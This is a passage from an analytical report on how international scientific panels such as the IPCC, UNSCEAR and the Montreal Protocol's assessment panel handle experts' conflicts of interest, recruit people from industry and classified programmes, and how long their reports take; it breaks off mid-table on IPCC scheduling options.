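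## How do panels deal with conflicts of interest?

A panel can lose readers' trust if one of its members stands to profit from its conclusions, even if it chose its members carefully. Most panels therefore require experts to declare their interests. Panels differ on what counts as a conflict, who decides, and how much they tell the public.

### Interests, biases and strong views

Suppose a panel is assessing a pesticide. A toxicologist who owns shares in the manufacturer has a conflict of interest, because the findings could make her richer or poorer. Her colleague has no money at stake but has argued for twenty years that the pesticide is harmless, so he has a strong view rather than a conflict of interest. He may be biased, or he may have read the studies carefully and be right.

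The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy (2011) uses "bias" for any strongly held view on an issue and reserves "conflict of interest" mainly for people who could make "a direct and material gain" from a report's conclusions. The IPCC manages bias by putting people with different views on the same team, but an author with a conflict of interest normally has to resolve it or leave.

Under the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, dated January 2026, academies should consider whether a candidate's past positions raise doubts about the candidate's ability to accept and respect different views. A strong view is therefore acceptable if its holder will still listen to the other side. This test is sensible but hard to apply, because candidates and their opponents tend to disagree about whether the candidate is open-minded.

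Critics can easily present a strong view as a conflict of interest. Friederike Otto of Imperial College London is one of three coordinating lead authors of a chapter that covers extreme weather in the IPCC's Seventh Assessment. She co-founded World Weather Attribution, which studies how much climate change made particular heatwaves or storms more likely or more severe. Lawsuits against oil companies, including one for $51 billion, have cited her work. In 2025 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argued that her role could harm the IPCC's reputation, and the advocacy arm of an American oil producers' association took up the complaint. Otto replied that she would be assessing peer-reviewed science and that her IPCC work had nothing to do with litigation (Clark, Schonhardt and Harvey, 2025, *Climate critics try to discredit IPCC author*).

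In the reported complaints, no one claimed that Otto would earn anything if an oil company lost in court. Experts have to tell the IPCC if they testify for a plaintiff, but not if a plaintiff cites their papers. Her critics have a stronger case about her professional standing, because the chapter will assess a kind of research that she helped to establish. But the same is true of almost any leading scientist who assesses their own field, and Otto shares the chapter with other authors and will have to respond to several rounds of outside review.

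### What IPCC authors must declare

The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after the InterAcademy Council's review recommended one, and last amended it in 2024. The policy applies to the Bureau, including the IPCC's chair, to coordinating lead authors, lead authors and review editors, and to the professional staff of the technical support units. The secretariat's staff follow the rules of the UN agencies that employ them. The policy does not require the government delegates who approve the summaries to declare anything.

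Experts fill in a form covering their jobs, consulting work, research funding, investments, patents and expert testimony. They also state who pays for their IPCC travel. They can leave out pension funds and other broadly diversified investments that they do not control. Only current interests count, which includes a pending job application but not the possibility of applying for a job one day.

Experts must disclose employment by an oil company on the form. They must also disclose an official post in a government agency, paid or unpaid, if outsiders might think it creates a conflict. Neither automatically disqualifies an expert, and the form states that answering "yes" need not prevent someone from taking part.

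The working group's Bureau reviews each author's form before the author starts work, and authors report any changes every year. The Bureau can pass a difficult case to the Conflict of Interest Committee, made up of the IPCC's elected leaders and two legal experts from its parent organisations. An author who disagrees with the Bureau's decision can also ask the committee to review it. Where appropriate, the government that nominated the author can also discuss the problem.

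An IPCC author with a conflict of interest can resolve it by selling shares, for example, or by staying out of the discussions it affects (recusal). An author who cannot resolve a conflict normally cannot serve. The committee may make an exception for an author with a "unique contribution", but it must publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author. Everything else stays confidential, and the IPCC destroys the disclosure forms five years after the assessment cycle ends.

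This procedure gives the working group Bureaus a difficult job, because they must judge the interests of people they have just selected. If a Bureau found a serious conflict, it would have to look for a replacement and might have to explain itself to the government that nominated the author. In February 2026 the committee reviewed 46 forms from Bureau members and the working groups' annual reports on their authors. The IPCC (2026) told governments that the committee had identified no conflict of interest in any of them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the authors had few relevant interests, had resolved them, or had interests that the Bureaus did not count as conflicts.

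### When the nominator does the checking

The InterAcademy Partnership considered fixed standards for conflicts of interest and rejected them. It reasoned that the most competent people in a field often hold several posts, and that a post that looks like a conflict on one study may bring useful knowledge to another. It decides case by case and relies heavily on the academy that nominated the candidate, which should know the person better.

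The Partnership gives academies a checklist of four questions. An academy should consider whether the candidate, or an organisation in which the candidate holds a position, could profit "financially or otherwise" from the study. It should also consider the candidate's past positions on the subject and any allegations of professional misconduct. The academy does not return the completed checklist. Prospective panel members then sign a short statement that they have no unacceptable conflicts. The statement does not cover bias, which the Partnership considers too subjective for it to judge.

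This approach is broader than the IPCC's in some ways, because it covers gains to an employer and can cover opinions from years ago. But the Partnership cannot tell whether an academy looked at the checklist. An academy that wants its candidate seated also has a reason to be lenient, and candidates who sign the statement decide for themselves what is "unacceptable".

Governments vet the experts on the Chemical Review Committee of the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals. Individual governments designate the experts, and the treaty's member governments appoint them jointly. The Rotterdam Convention's *Declaration of conflicts of interest* gives governments "primary responsibility" for preventing conflicts and requires them to exercise due diligence before they put anyone forward. The expert submits a declaration through the government to the secretariat, which can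 share it with the other governments where appropriate. Another government may therefore notice a problem that the expert's own government overlooked. But a ministry in a country with a large pesticide industry probably won't be the first to object to an expert who shares its outlook.

UNSCEAR's conflict-of-interest requirements for delegates are harder to establish. The General Assembly's membership rules apply to states and do not cover the interests of the scientists they send. The committee may collect declarations of interest internally, but it does not seem to publish them or any detailed policy for delegates. In practice, each state appears to be the main judge of its own representatives. Outsiders may not hear of complaints either; according to Molitor, the Belgian letter was left out of the minutes.

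UNEP's *Proposal for a conflict-of-interest policy for the science-policy panel* (2023) gave governments a draft policy to discuss for the UN's panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. It closely followed the IPCC's policy but changed several details. A conflict would exist if an individual "or an organization" stood to gain. Experts would declare relevant research funding from any source, whereas the IPCC's definition mentions only private-sector support. A central committee of fourteen would review every author's form, and people with a well-reasoned concern about a possible conflict could write to the panel's Bureau.

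| Panel | Who checks an expert's interests | Who can see the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | The working group's Bureau, for authors; a central committee for Bureau members and referred cases | The reviewing bodies and their staff |
| InterAcademy Partnership | Mainly the nominating academy | The academy keeps the checklist; the Partnership gets a signed statement |
| Rotterdam Convention committee | Mainly the expert's government | That government and the secretariat; other governments where appropriate |
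| Chemicals and pollution panel (2023 draft) | A central committee | The committee and the secretariat |

### An Aramco economist and five petroleum researchers

Mustafa Babiker, a Sudanese economist, has worked since 2006 for Saudi Aramco, the world's largest oil company. In August 2025 the IPCC named him a coordinating lead author for the Seventh Assessment, after the Saudi government nominated him (Mathiesen (2025), in illuminem's news digest *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report*). The chapter he will help lead covers the role of corporations in global warming, among other topics, according to the digest.

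The IPCC's *Final Participants List AR7 Scoping Meeting* (2025) gives Babiker's affiliation as Saudi Aramco. Julia Steinberger, a professor at the University of Lausanne, recalled meeting him at breakfast when she first worked on an IPCC report and asking whether his job was a conflict of interest. He answered that he had declared it on his form. This account comes from *Pracownicy giganta naftowego piszą kluczowy raport klimatyczny?* (2026), the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's summary of an investigation by The Guardian.

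Whether the job is a conflict depends on which part of the IPCC's policy one applies. The main definition includes interests that could give "any person or organization" an unfair advantage. Aramco could plausibly benefit from a chapter that was lenient toward oil companies, so Babiker has at least a potential conflict under this definition. The next paragraph covers only individuals who could secure a direct and material gain. Nobody has suggested that Babiker's pay depends on what his chapter concludes, so he has no conflict under this narrower wording.

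The IPCC seems to prefer the narrower reading. It told reporters that professional affiliations were not in themselves a conflict of interest and that the situations the reporters had raised could be resolved, according to a blog's Spanish version of a French news report (Agracia, 2026, *11 investigadores del IPCC, señalados por sus vínculos con Arabia Saudita*). If Babiker has agreed to stay out of certain discussions, the IPCC does not have to tell anyone, because it must publish a conflict only when the author cannot resolve it and stays anyway.

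Five other authors work at the King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center (KAPSARC). The Saudi government funds this think tank, the country's energy minister chairs it, and one of its stated aims is to develop the Saudi energy sector. All five are in Working Group III, where only Imperial College London and an Austrian research institute have as many authors. They have to declare their jobs because their employer clearly has an interest in the subject. But their personal gain from a sentence about oil is even harder to identify than Babiker's, because the centre is not a company with profits to share. All five pass easily under the narrow reading, but a reviewer applying the 2023 draft for the chemicals panel would have to ask whether the centre itself could gain.

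The Guardian's reporters looked at the biographies of 223 Working Group III authors and found 20 cases that raised concerns, more than half of them involving Saudi institutions. One was Diego Armando Moya Pinta, a lead author of the chapter on energy systems, who has worked for Aramco since 2022. The IPCC's public list gives only his honorary position at Imperial College London, though he may have declared the Aramco job on his confidential form. Tandon used the same list in 2025 and counted one Aramco employee, although there were at least two.

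Kevin Elliott, a research ethics specialist at Michigan State University, told The Guardian that a case like Moya Pinta's should definitely come under the IPCC's conflict rules. There is no public evidence that Moya Pinta, Babiker or the KAPSARC researchers have distorted a report. Their cases could still matter, because one purpose of the policy is to avoid giving a reasonable person grounds to discount the IPCC's work.

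The dispute goes back to at least 2017, when 108 environmental organisations protested that senior employees of ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco were helping to write the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, and said this broke the IPCC's policy (Global Policy Forum's *ExxonMobil and SaudiAramco to write intergovernmental report on impacts of global warming* (2017)). For the Sixth Assessment, a senior Aramco employee co-led a chapter and a longtime Chevron employee was review editor of the chapter on energy systems, according to Truthout's *IPCC Reports Analysis of Fossil Fuel Industry Excluded From Policymakers Brief*. The IPCC has evidently been consistent in allowing such appointments.

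### The Greenpeace author

In 2011 the complaint came from the opposite side and concerned an IPCC author who worked for Greenpeace. In May the IPCC released the summary of a special report on renewable energy, and opened its press release with the statement that renewables could supply close to 80% of the world's energy by 2050. The report covered 164 scenarios and examined four in depth, and the figure came from the most optimistic of those four. Greenpeace had commissioned that scenario, and Sven Teske, the employee who had helped to develop it, was a lead author of the chapter that assessed it.

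*IPCC WG3 and the Greenpeace Karaoke*, a 2011 post on the blog Climate Audit, called it "totally unacceptable" for a Greenpeace employee to have assessed his own work, and demanded that everyone in the IPCC's Working Group III be dismissed. The group's co-chair, Edenhofer, replied in *Different views ensure IPCC balance* that leading experts will often have written some of the studies they assess. He cited a US National Academy of Sciences rule that this is generally not a conflict of interest when their own work is only part of the material. The German Aerospace Center had carried out the study behind the disputed scenario, a peer-reviewed journal had published it, and the whole chapter team had chosen the scenario as one of four.

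Carbon Brief's *IPCC SRREN report reveals legitimate issues with the organisation's communications* (2011) criticised the press release for giving one optimistic scenario so much prominence. It found no evidence that Teske had influenced the release or the summary, and he was not among the summary's 42 authors. He was one of nine lead authors of his chapter, and another was from the Petroleum Corporation of Jamaica. Skeptical Science's *McManufactured Controversy* counted three contributors from Chevron and one from a mining company elsewhere in the report.

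Edenhofer's defence is convincing on the main charge, that Greenpeace had dictated the conclusions, but less complete on the choice of the four scenarios. A team decision limits any one member's influence, but Teske was on the team, and Edenhofer does not make clear whether Teske took part in the decision. If Teske had left the room while the others chose, and the IPCC had recorded it, the critics would have had much less to complain about.

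The IPCC was still working out how to apply its new policy when the row began. Under the finished rules, Teske would have had to declare his job but would probably have kept his place, because he stood to make no obvious personal gain. The same reasoning applies to Babiker. Anyone who wants to keep one man and expel the other has to show a relevant difference between them, such as Aramco's much larger financial stake or Babiker's more senior role on his chapter.

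### Money is easier to catch than loyalty

Conflict-of-interest policies work best on interests that a person can sell or refuse. If an author owns shares in a battery company, a reviewer can see the problem and the author can sell the shares. A civil servant whose minister opposes a carbon tax has no such asset to sell, but may know which conclusions would be awkward at work and may hope for promotion.

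The IPCC's form covers official posts in government, so an author who holds one would often declare it. The difficulty is that the reviewers then apply a definition of conflict of interest based on gain. The policy has one rule aimed directly at loyalty to a state, which says that people who help write a report should avoid approving its text on a government's behalf. But according to Rzeczpospolita, one of the IPCC's vice-chairs works for the Saudi government and represents it in international climate negotiations. The rule does not forbid this, because those negotiations are separate from the approval of IPCC reports.

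Governments are also unlikely to flag an expert's loyalty to them as a conflict of interest. A ministry that vets its own expert for the Rotterdam committee can ask about shares and consulting fees, but it is unlikely to report that the expert is too loyal to the ministry. Governments also approved the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy, and they had little reason to classify working for them as a conflict.

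Banning government employees would be a bad solution because it would remove many weather-service scientists and most of EFSA's experts. It could also miss people who depend on a state without being its officials or citizens. Tandon found that 13 Seventh Assessment authors are based at Saudi institutions but only five are Saudi citizens. A foreign researcher whose job and residence permit depend on a Saudi employer may feel more pressure than a Saudi professor abroad.

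It would help panels to ask more specific questions, such as whether an expert speaks or negotiates for a government on the subject of the report, and whether the expert's employer can forbid or punish a published conclusion. A scientist at an independent weather agency could answer no to both, but a climate negotiator would have to answer yes to at least one. So would many company employees, which means the questions would also reveal some commercial loyalties that a test of personal gain misses.

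Even a perfect conflict-of-interest policy for authors would not cover government delegates, whose job is to openly represent their states. Truthout cites leaked reports that Saudi representatives, during the approval of the Sixth Assessment's summary on cutting emissions, pushed for more references to carbon capture and weaker language on closing down fossil fuel production. Rules on authors' interests can make the chapters more trustworthy, but they cannot protect the summary from this kind of bargaining.

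### Exclude, disclose, recuse or balance?

Excluding experts who have conflicts of interest is the clearest response, and it reassures readers who would never trust an oil company's employee to write about oil. But the panel loses whatever those experts know, a problem IARC faces with industry-funded research. A broad rule would also give campaigners an incentive to get opponents disqualified. Critics of Otto and Teske would have used such a rule, as would critics of Babiker.

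Disclosure burdens a panel less, but confidential disclosure mainly informs the people who chose the expert. Publishing every detail of someone's investments could deter good candidates, but a panel could keep those details private and still publish each member's current employers, main research funders and paid advisory work. In Moya Pinta's case, this would have meant adding one line to a public list.

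Recusal suits narrow interests. An author with a patent on one method of capturing carbon dioxide can leave the discussion of that method and still work on the rest of the chapter. But an Aramco employee could hardly avoid every discussion of oil in a chapter on energy systems, and anyone who co-leads a chapter has to settle disagreements throughout it.

Balancing a panel's membership is the right way to handle strong views, since nobody can divest an opinion or set it aside. It works less well for financial interests, because an author with money at stake may be unable to concede a point that a stubborn colleague would eventually give up. Balance also depends on the whole team, while disclosure forms cover one person at a time. The energy systems chapter, for example, has both Moya Pinta and an author from a Saudi petroleum university who did joint research with Aramco while working for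 the IPCC. A Bureau could reasonably accept either of them alone but reconsider having both.

Panels should consider a person's role as much as the person when judging a conflict of interest. An employee of a company or campaign group with a large stake in a chapter's conclusions should not lead that chapter, and neither should a government's negotiator. They could still comment on the drafts as outside reviewers, where their arguments and the authors' replies can go on record. A panel would lose little knowledge this way, although it might lose some goodwill from a government that wanted its nominee in charge.

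## How can a panel recruit people from industry, secret programmes and security agencies?

Company engineers and weapons scientists can improve a report even as outside reviewers, but only if their employers let them say what they know. These people hold much of the knowledge about catastrophic risks. University scientists can model how smoke spreads through the atmosphere, but weapons laboratories and military planners know more about how governments might use bombs and what bombs do to cities. Vaccine makers know how quickly their factories could switch to a new product, and AI companies can examine models that outsiders have not seen.

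Sometimes an agency also holds many of the measurements. In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission ran the nuclear weapons programme and had stations around the world to collect fallout from its tests. Anyone who wanted to judge how dangerous the tests were needed figures from the agency responsible for them.

### What keeps these experts away

Secrecy law is the hardest barrier to overcome. According to the US Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments*, an order from the 1990s let people see classified information only after an agency had found them eligible. The principle still applies, so a government can keep a scientist out of the secret part of a panel's work without objecting to their appointment. People with a clearance cannot cite the classified material they have read, and may hesitate to comment even on public estimates for fear of seeming to confirm them.

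An international panel faces the further problem that each government clears people only for its own secrets. Close allies sometimes share theirs, as when American, British and Canadian officials met in the 1950s to review the effects of radiation. But a panel with Indian, Russian and Chinese members could not expect all of them to be cleared to see the same American file.

Employers can also refuse to release people whose knowledge is not secret. According to *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the time of a company's best experts is among its most valuable assets, and few companies want to spend it helping officials restrict their products. Companies that do take part usually give vague advice or defend what they already do.

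Trade secrets make it harder to check for conflicts of interest. When governments decided to create the UN's panel on chemicals and waste, they wanted it to handle such conflicts and "safeguard commercially sensitive information", according to UNEP's *Procedures for Addressing Conflicts of Interest*. These aims can clash, because a chemist who must keep a product under development secret cannot disclose a financial interest in it.

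Finally, a panel may withhold material it is free to publish, because too much detail about how a pathogen could spread or how a safeguard could fail might help an attacker. A panel of only university scientists would face this problem too, and might handle it worse, because the people best able to recognise dangerous detail often work in secret programmes.

### The 1956 study of atomic radiation

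In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll exposed Marshall Islanders and Japanese fishermen to fallout. Alarm over nuclear testing led governments to found UNSCEAR, and it also led the US National Academy of Sciences to start its own study in 1955, funded by the Rockefeller Foundation. The academy's president, Detlev Bronk, brought together about 100 American scientists in six committees, on subjects from genetics to waste disposal.

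Some of these scientists were government employees or senior government advisers, but they took part as individual citizens. The head of research at the US Weather Bureau chaired the committee on meteorology. Shields Warren, who chaired the committee on disease, had directed the Atomic Energy Commission's biology and medicine division until 1952.

The committees seem to have relied on published data. A month after they reported, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (1956), told the president's disarmament adviser that the study contained no major data that were new to the Commission or missing from the open literature. Readers of the study could not tell whether the Commission had already published everything important, whether it had kept important data from the committees, or whether members knew such data but could not print them.

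The academy avoided the most secret subject, atomic war. Bronk said he could not define such a war, so he asked the committees to consider only peacetime activities, including weapons tests. This made it much easier for government scientists to take part, but the public learned nothing from the study about the effects of an atomic war.

Officials were more involved in the study than readers would have guessed. In a draft press release, the National Academy of Sciences (1956) acknowledged that the Commission and the Defense Department had "cooperated" in it, but called the reports "private and independent". The academy's scientists had negotiated carefully with the Commission and with Britain's Medical Research Council, a government body that was preparing a similar report. The academy's archive, catalogued in its *Organized Collections*, has files on cooperation with both bodies and with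 the State Department.

These negotiations weaken one of the study's apparent strengths. Strauss remarked on how well the American and British reports agreed, considering "the independence of the two studies". Agreement between two groups is good evidence for their conclusion if they worked separately, but much weaker evidence if they discussed what to write.

The study departed from the Commission's view in places. The academy recommended limits on people's exposure to radiation and warned that any dose to the reproductive organs could cause harmful mutations. Its meteorologists thought fallout stayed in the upper atmosphere for about ten years, twice as long as the Commission believed. But the academy found that testing at the current rate was not dangerous, which suited the government. An official analysis called the report "totally reassuring" about weapons tests. The State Department's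 *Critique of the Report of the National Academy of Sciences* (1956) has almost the same text as that analysis and, according to a note filed with it, went to every American embassy.

The agreement among the academy's own scientists was fragile, and some later became disaffected. The government employees served as individuals, which freed them from formal instructions but did not help readers find out what officials had seen, suggested or opposed before publication.

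### Engineers on the ozone panel

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises governments on how fast industry can replace these chemicals. The people who organised the panel's predecessor in late 1988 quickly decided that private companies had most of the knowledge they needed. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, 110 experts from 22 countries had the first report ready in July 1989. Most of them came from companies that used the chemicals. Negotiators distrusted the companies that made CFCs, because those companies had a long history of obstruction, and kept their experts out until 1990.

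Governments nominate the 18 to 22 members of the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel through national focal points, and the treaty's member states jointly appoint them for terms of up to four years. The panel also has five technical committees of about 20 members each. Anyone who nominates a committee member must consult the national focal point, but the committee's co-chairs make the appointment, in consultation with the main panel. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* describes how the panel publishes a list of the expertise it has and lacks, and how the panel's co-chairs can suggest names to governments, both of which help to reach people in industry.

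If the fire-suppression committee has nobody who understands aircraft engines, it can advertise the gap. A co-chair who knows a suitable engineer in Britain can also ask the British focal point to nominate her. She would then serve in a personal capacity and could not also represent Britain in the treaty's negotiations.

*The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* gives the panel much of the credit for the treaty's success. In 1979 the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, had estimated that the United States could cut its use of CFCs by no more than 25% at any price, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had put the limit at 50%. Both had surveyed or interviewed companies and accepted much of the industry's case. After 1987, countries cut ozone-depleting chemicals by 95% in about 15 years. The panel repeatedly reported that faster cuts were possible,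 and its reports were usually right or slightly cautious.

Companies cooperated this time because the treaty already required a 50% cut in CFCs and a stricter limit seemed likely. A refrigerator manufacturer urgently needed a substitute, and the panel's working groups let its engineers look for one with competitors without breaking competition law. The engineers also learned where the market was going and brought new methods back to their industries, so the panel helped speed up the change it was assessing.

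The panel controlled bias by putting rivals in the same group. If the maker of one solvent exaggerated its performance, a competitor or customer in the group would know enough to object. This worked less well when a judgement could make or ruin a particular firm, because experts then held back information. It also failed when companies thought they could block further controls, because they then had little reason to send good people.

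Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, is more sceptical. He argues that the largest CFC producers accepted the phase-out once they expected to profit from substitutes, and notes that most members of the expert panels on CFCs came from industry. The treaty did much worse with methyl bromide, a pesticide used mainly on strawberries and tomatoes. Experts with ties to the methyl bromide industry disputed whether the alternatives worked, American growers wanted to keep using it, and the United States obtained exemptions well beyond the 2005 deadline.

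Although their tones differ, both accounts attribute industry's help with CFCs to the companies' own interests. Methyl bromide came under the same treaty and expert panel, but the outcome was different, so good rules for nominating engineers are not enough if their employers prefer the status quo. Vaccine makers might gain from a report that recommends more spare capacity, but a weapons laboratory has no similar commercial reason to help a panel on nuclear war.

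According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's member states have called it "essential to avoid even the appearance" of a conflict between panel members' interests and their duties. Yet industry employees still hold senior posts. Takeshi Eriguchi, who co-chairs the committee on medical and chemical uses, is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese company that makes HFCs, substitutes that the treaty now also restricts. AGC pays for his work on the panel. Adam Chattaway, who co-chairs the fire-suppression committee, works for Collins Aerospace, which makes fire-suppression systems.

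All this is public because the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members* publishes each member's declaration in full, whereas the IPCC keeps its authors' forms confidential. But readers cannot watch Eriguchi or Chattaway at work, because the panel allows no observers and shows its drafts only to members and people they designate. Disclosure alone is a weaker safeguard than keeping company employees out of leading roles, though the two members' colleagues include academics, officials and consultants who know the same technology.

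The panel also lets members withhold an interest if disclosing it would harm national security or reveal confidential commercial or government information. They must declare that they are withholding something and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. Eriguchi and Chattaway both stated that they had withheld nothing.

This rule would suit a company scientist with one secret project, who could still contribute to the rest of a report. It would be much less useful for a weapons designer whose whole career is classified. If she had to leave every discussion of weapons, the panel would lose the knowledge it recruited her for.

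### Cleared members on the 2025 nuclear war study

The US National Academies tried to use secret information directly in a more recent study, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Congress ordered the study in its defence act for the 2021 financial year, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, paid for it. It came out on 25 June 2025 (Ross, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, 2025).

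The academies put 15 people on the committee, only four of whom were members of an academy. The others included a retired senior federal official, an employee of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the government, and researchers from three national laboratories, among them the weapons laboratory at Livermore. The committee also had academics, such as Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the National Academies, all the members served as individuals and did not represent their employers.

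The committee worked in two phases, and only members with the necessary clearances could join the classified one. Those members examined the models that predict how much smoke and other material nuclear explosions would put into the air. Their interim report is classified, but the National Academies required an unclassified summary that left out specific war scenarios. The summary was to be "parametric", meaning that it would show how the results change with the assumptions, without revealing which assumptions matched a real war plan.

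The whole committee then reviewed the public science on fires, climate, farming and society, drawing on the summary where necessary. This public phase also covered research on fires and soot, so an outside scientist can partly check the committee's account against published studies, but cannot find out whether the classified models predict more smoke or less.

The committee also had less to disclose because it was cautious. It ran no models, did not link particular scenarios to particular outcomes, and excluded radioactive fallout, as its instructions required. It based four sample scenarios on available estimates of the world's arsenals and recommended that the National Nuclear Security Administration bring experts together to write better ones. That agency can probably find people who know how a war might be fought, but it is also part of the weapons programme, and outsiders may be unable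 to check the assumptions it chooses.

The sponsoring agency was unusually close to the work. The committee thanked two of the agency's employees as "key to the success of this study", and the agency helped organise some of the committee's meetings. It also took part in releasing the report, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. None of this shows that the agency influenced the findings, and a committee that needs secret documents has to work with whoever holds them. But a reader who distrusts the agency has little except the reputations of the members with security clearances by which to judge the findings.

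### Which devices work best?

An international panel could combine several devices to reach this kind of knowledge.

| Device | What the panel gains | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Retired officials | Someone who knows which questions to ask | Whether secrecy rules or old loyalties keep them quiet |
| Cleared subgroup with a restricted annex | Direct use of secret evidence | The evidence itself, and who failed to get a clearance |
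| Closed hearings | Franker testimony from companies and officials | Who said what, and what the panel left out |
| Written questions to agencies | Answers that the panel can publish | Whether the answers are complete |
| Public summary of secret work | Findings that anyone can read and quote | Whether the summary is faithful to the full version |

Retired officials are the easiest to recruit, since they no longer need an employer's permission to serve. But they must still keep secrets, and their knowledge goes out of date. Shields Warren, for example, left the Atomic Energy Commission two years before the Bikini test that made the 1956 study necessary. Retired officials are probably most useful for helping a panel frame its questions and recognise evasive answers.

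With little effort, a panel could send the same written questions to every nuclear-armed state and publish the replies, including any refusals. An agency can still answer truthfully and reveal little, as Strauss did when he assured the disarmament adviser that the academy had found nothing new. Precise questions would help, such as whether the agency holds unpublished estimates of how much smoke a burning city produces.

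Closed hearings are justified when a company wants to explain a process that its competitors could copy. The panel should at least announce the topic and name the witnesses, as the 2025 committee did when it listed the people who had briefed it. Secrecy about the panel's existence or methods is much harder to defend. According to E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*, a federal judge rebuked the US Department of Energy for having a report on climate science written in secret. The department had argued that the transparency law did not apply because the report only reviewed published research.

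A restricted annex is justified only when secret evidence could change the conclusion. Otherwise it makes the public report look incomplete needlessly. If a panel needs one, the cleared members should sign a public statement that the summary is fair, and any who disagree should be able to say so without revealing why. Readers would then at least know whether the people who saw the evidence agreed.

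### Who should nominate them?

Government nomination is the best way to reach people who still work in secret programmes, because the government that nominates them can also clear them and order their employer to release them. State delegation would reach the same people, but their governments could recall them. Under either model, a government could send its most discreet expert instead of its best-informed one without outsiders ever knowing.

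Academies can find such people if a government cooperates, as the 2025 committee shows. The academies choose the committee, but officials decide which members see the secret material, so the government has something close to a veto over the classified part of the work, though none over the rest. A chair who picks the members would have the same difficulty, because even a former president who might persuade a retired general to join could not clear anyone to read the general's old files.

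An open call works well for people whose employers do not object and who can contribute from published research. Such people on the UN's two open-call panels include a Los Alamos scientist and four employees of large technology companies. To recruit from industry, a panel could combine an open call with the ozone panel's method of advertising gaps in expertise and letting the co-chairs suggest names. A ministry would not need to approve each engineer.

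Whoever nominates the experts with access to secrets, a panel should also seat experts in the same subject who have no such access. They can compare the restricted group's summary with public research and ask about any difference. Experts from rival states would be a stronger check, because a Russian and an American weapons scientist are unlikely to have the same reasons for staying silent. Agreement between them would be persuasive only if they had reached their estimates separately. The American and British scientists of 1956 had not entirely done so.

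## Which models work quickly, and which do governments heed?

Even well-chosen experts are little help to a government if they report after it has decided. The academies reviewed the IPCC in less than six months, while an IPCC assessment takes years. How each body chose its experts explains very little of that difference.

### From mandate to report

The table separates the time each body spent finding people from the time it spent writing, reviewing and approving. For the IPCC, the count starts at the session where governments agreed on the outlines and ends with the last of the three working group reports.

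| Body | Start | Choosing people | Writing, review and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, Sixth Assessment | September 2017 | 7 months | 48 months | 55 months |
| IPCC, Seventh Assessment | March 2025 | 5½ months | 37 to 47 months, under the dates now on offer | 42 to 52 months |
| UNSCEAR, Fukushima | March 2011 (the accident) | No separate figure; delegations already in place | No separate figure | 37 months |
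| Academy review of the IPCC | March 2010 | About 2 months | Under 4 months | Under 6 months |
| Pandemic panel | May 2020 | 3½ months | 8 months | 12 months |
| UN AI panel | August 2025 | 5½ months | 4½ months, to a preliminary report | 10 months |

Where the dates are public, choosing people took two to seven months. The IPCC's Seventh Assessment relied on national focal points and the AI panel on an open call and a General Assembly vote, but both took the same time. Screening the AI panel's applicants took about three months, and the General Assembly voted only eight days after the Secretary-General announced his list.

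The tasks were too different for the models to be ranked by these totals. The academies examined one organisation's procedures. The AI panel's first report was preliminary, and its next is due fifteen months after the members took their seats. IPCC authors assess a whole field and answer two rounds of comments before governments approve the summaries.

UNSCEAR had 21 delegations in place when the Fukushima reactors melted down, but it still took just over three years to publish its full report. It didn't have to search for delegates, but its experts had to wait for measurements and then calculate doses from them. Admitting a new member state takes even longer.

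The IPCC takes a long time to start looking for authors. The session that settled the sixth assessment cycle's timetable came 23 months after the cycle began, according to the dates in Carbon Brief's history of the cycles. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and governments took 19 months to agree on the outlines and still have not agreed on when the reports should come out.

### Six meetings without a date

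The 2015 Paris Agreement commits governments to a review of their collective progress on climate change every five years, called the global stocktake. The first ended in Dubai in 2023, and the second will end at the COP33 climate summit in November 2028. In Dubai, governments invited the IPCC to consider how to "best align" its work with later stocktakes.

IPCC cycles have recently lasted about seven years, so they drift out of step with a five-yearly review. The IPCC anticipated this problem. In 2017 it considered five-year cycles, ten-year cycles with an update halfway, and special reports written for each review, but the task group that studied these ideas ended in deadlock, according to Bomzan (2026) in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. Bomzan writes for Third World Network, a campaign group that observes the sessions, and the article leans towards the countries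 that want more time.

The current dispute began at the IPCC's meeting in Istanbul in January 2024. Governments decided against replacing the main assessment with a series of shorter reports, and agreed that the synthesis report, which sums up the whole cycle, would appear in 2029. Most also accepted that the three working group reports should be ready by the end of 2028. But a few "strenuously objected", according to Carbon Brief, and one person at the meeting attributed most of the resistance to Saudi Arabia, China and India. Because the IPCC works by consensus, these few objections were enough to prevent agreement on the 2028 date.

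At the next meeting, in Sofia, the working groups' co-chairs proposed finishing the reports between May and August 2028, but the proposal failed. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025) records that the Hangzhou session in early 2025 ran more than 30 hours over time. That session settled the outlines but not the dates. In Lima that October, the co-chairs proposed longer review periods and a September 2028 date for the last report, but governments still could not agree. The provisional agenda for Bangkok in March 2026 left out the timetable. Countries including Algeria, China, Egypt, India and Kenya objected, and the session did not agree on how to resolve the dispute.

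In Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates came up with seven possible schedules and cut them to four before the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Limiting climate change | Reports ready before COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
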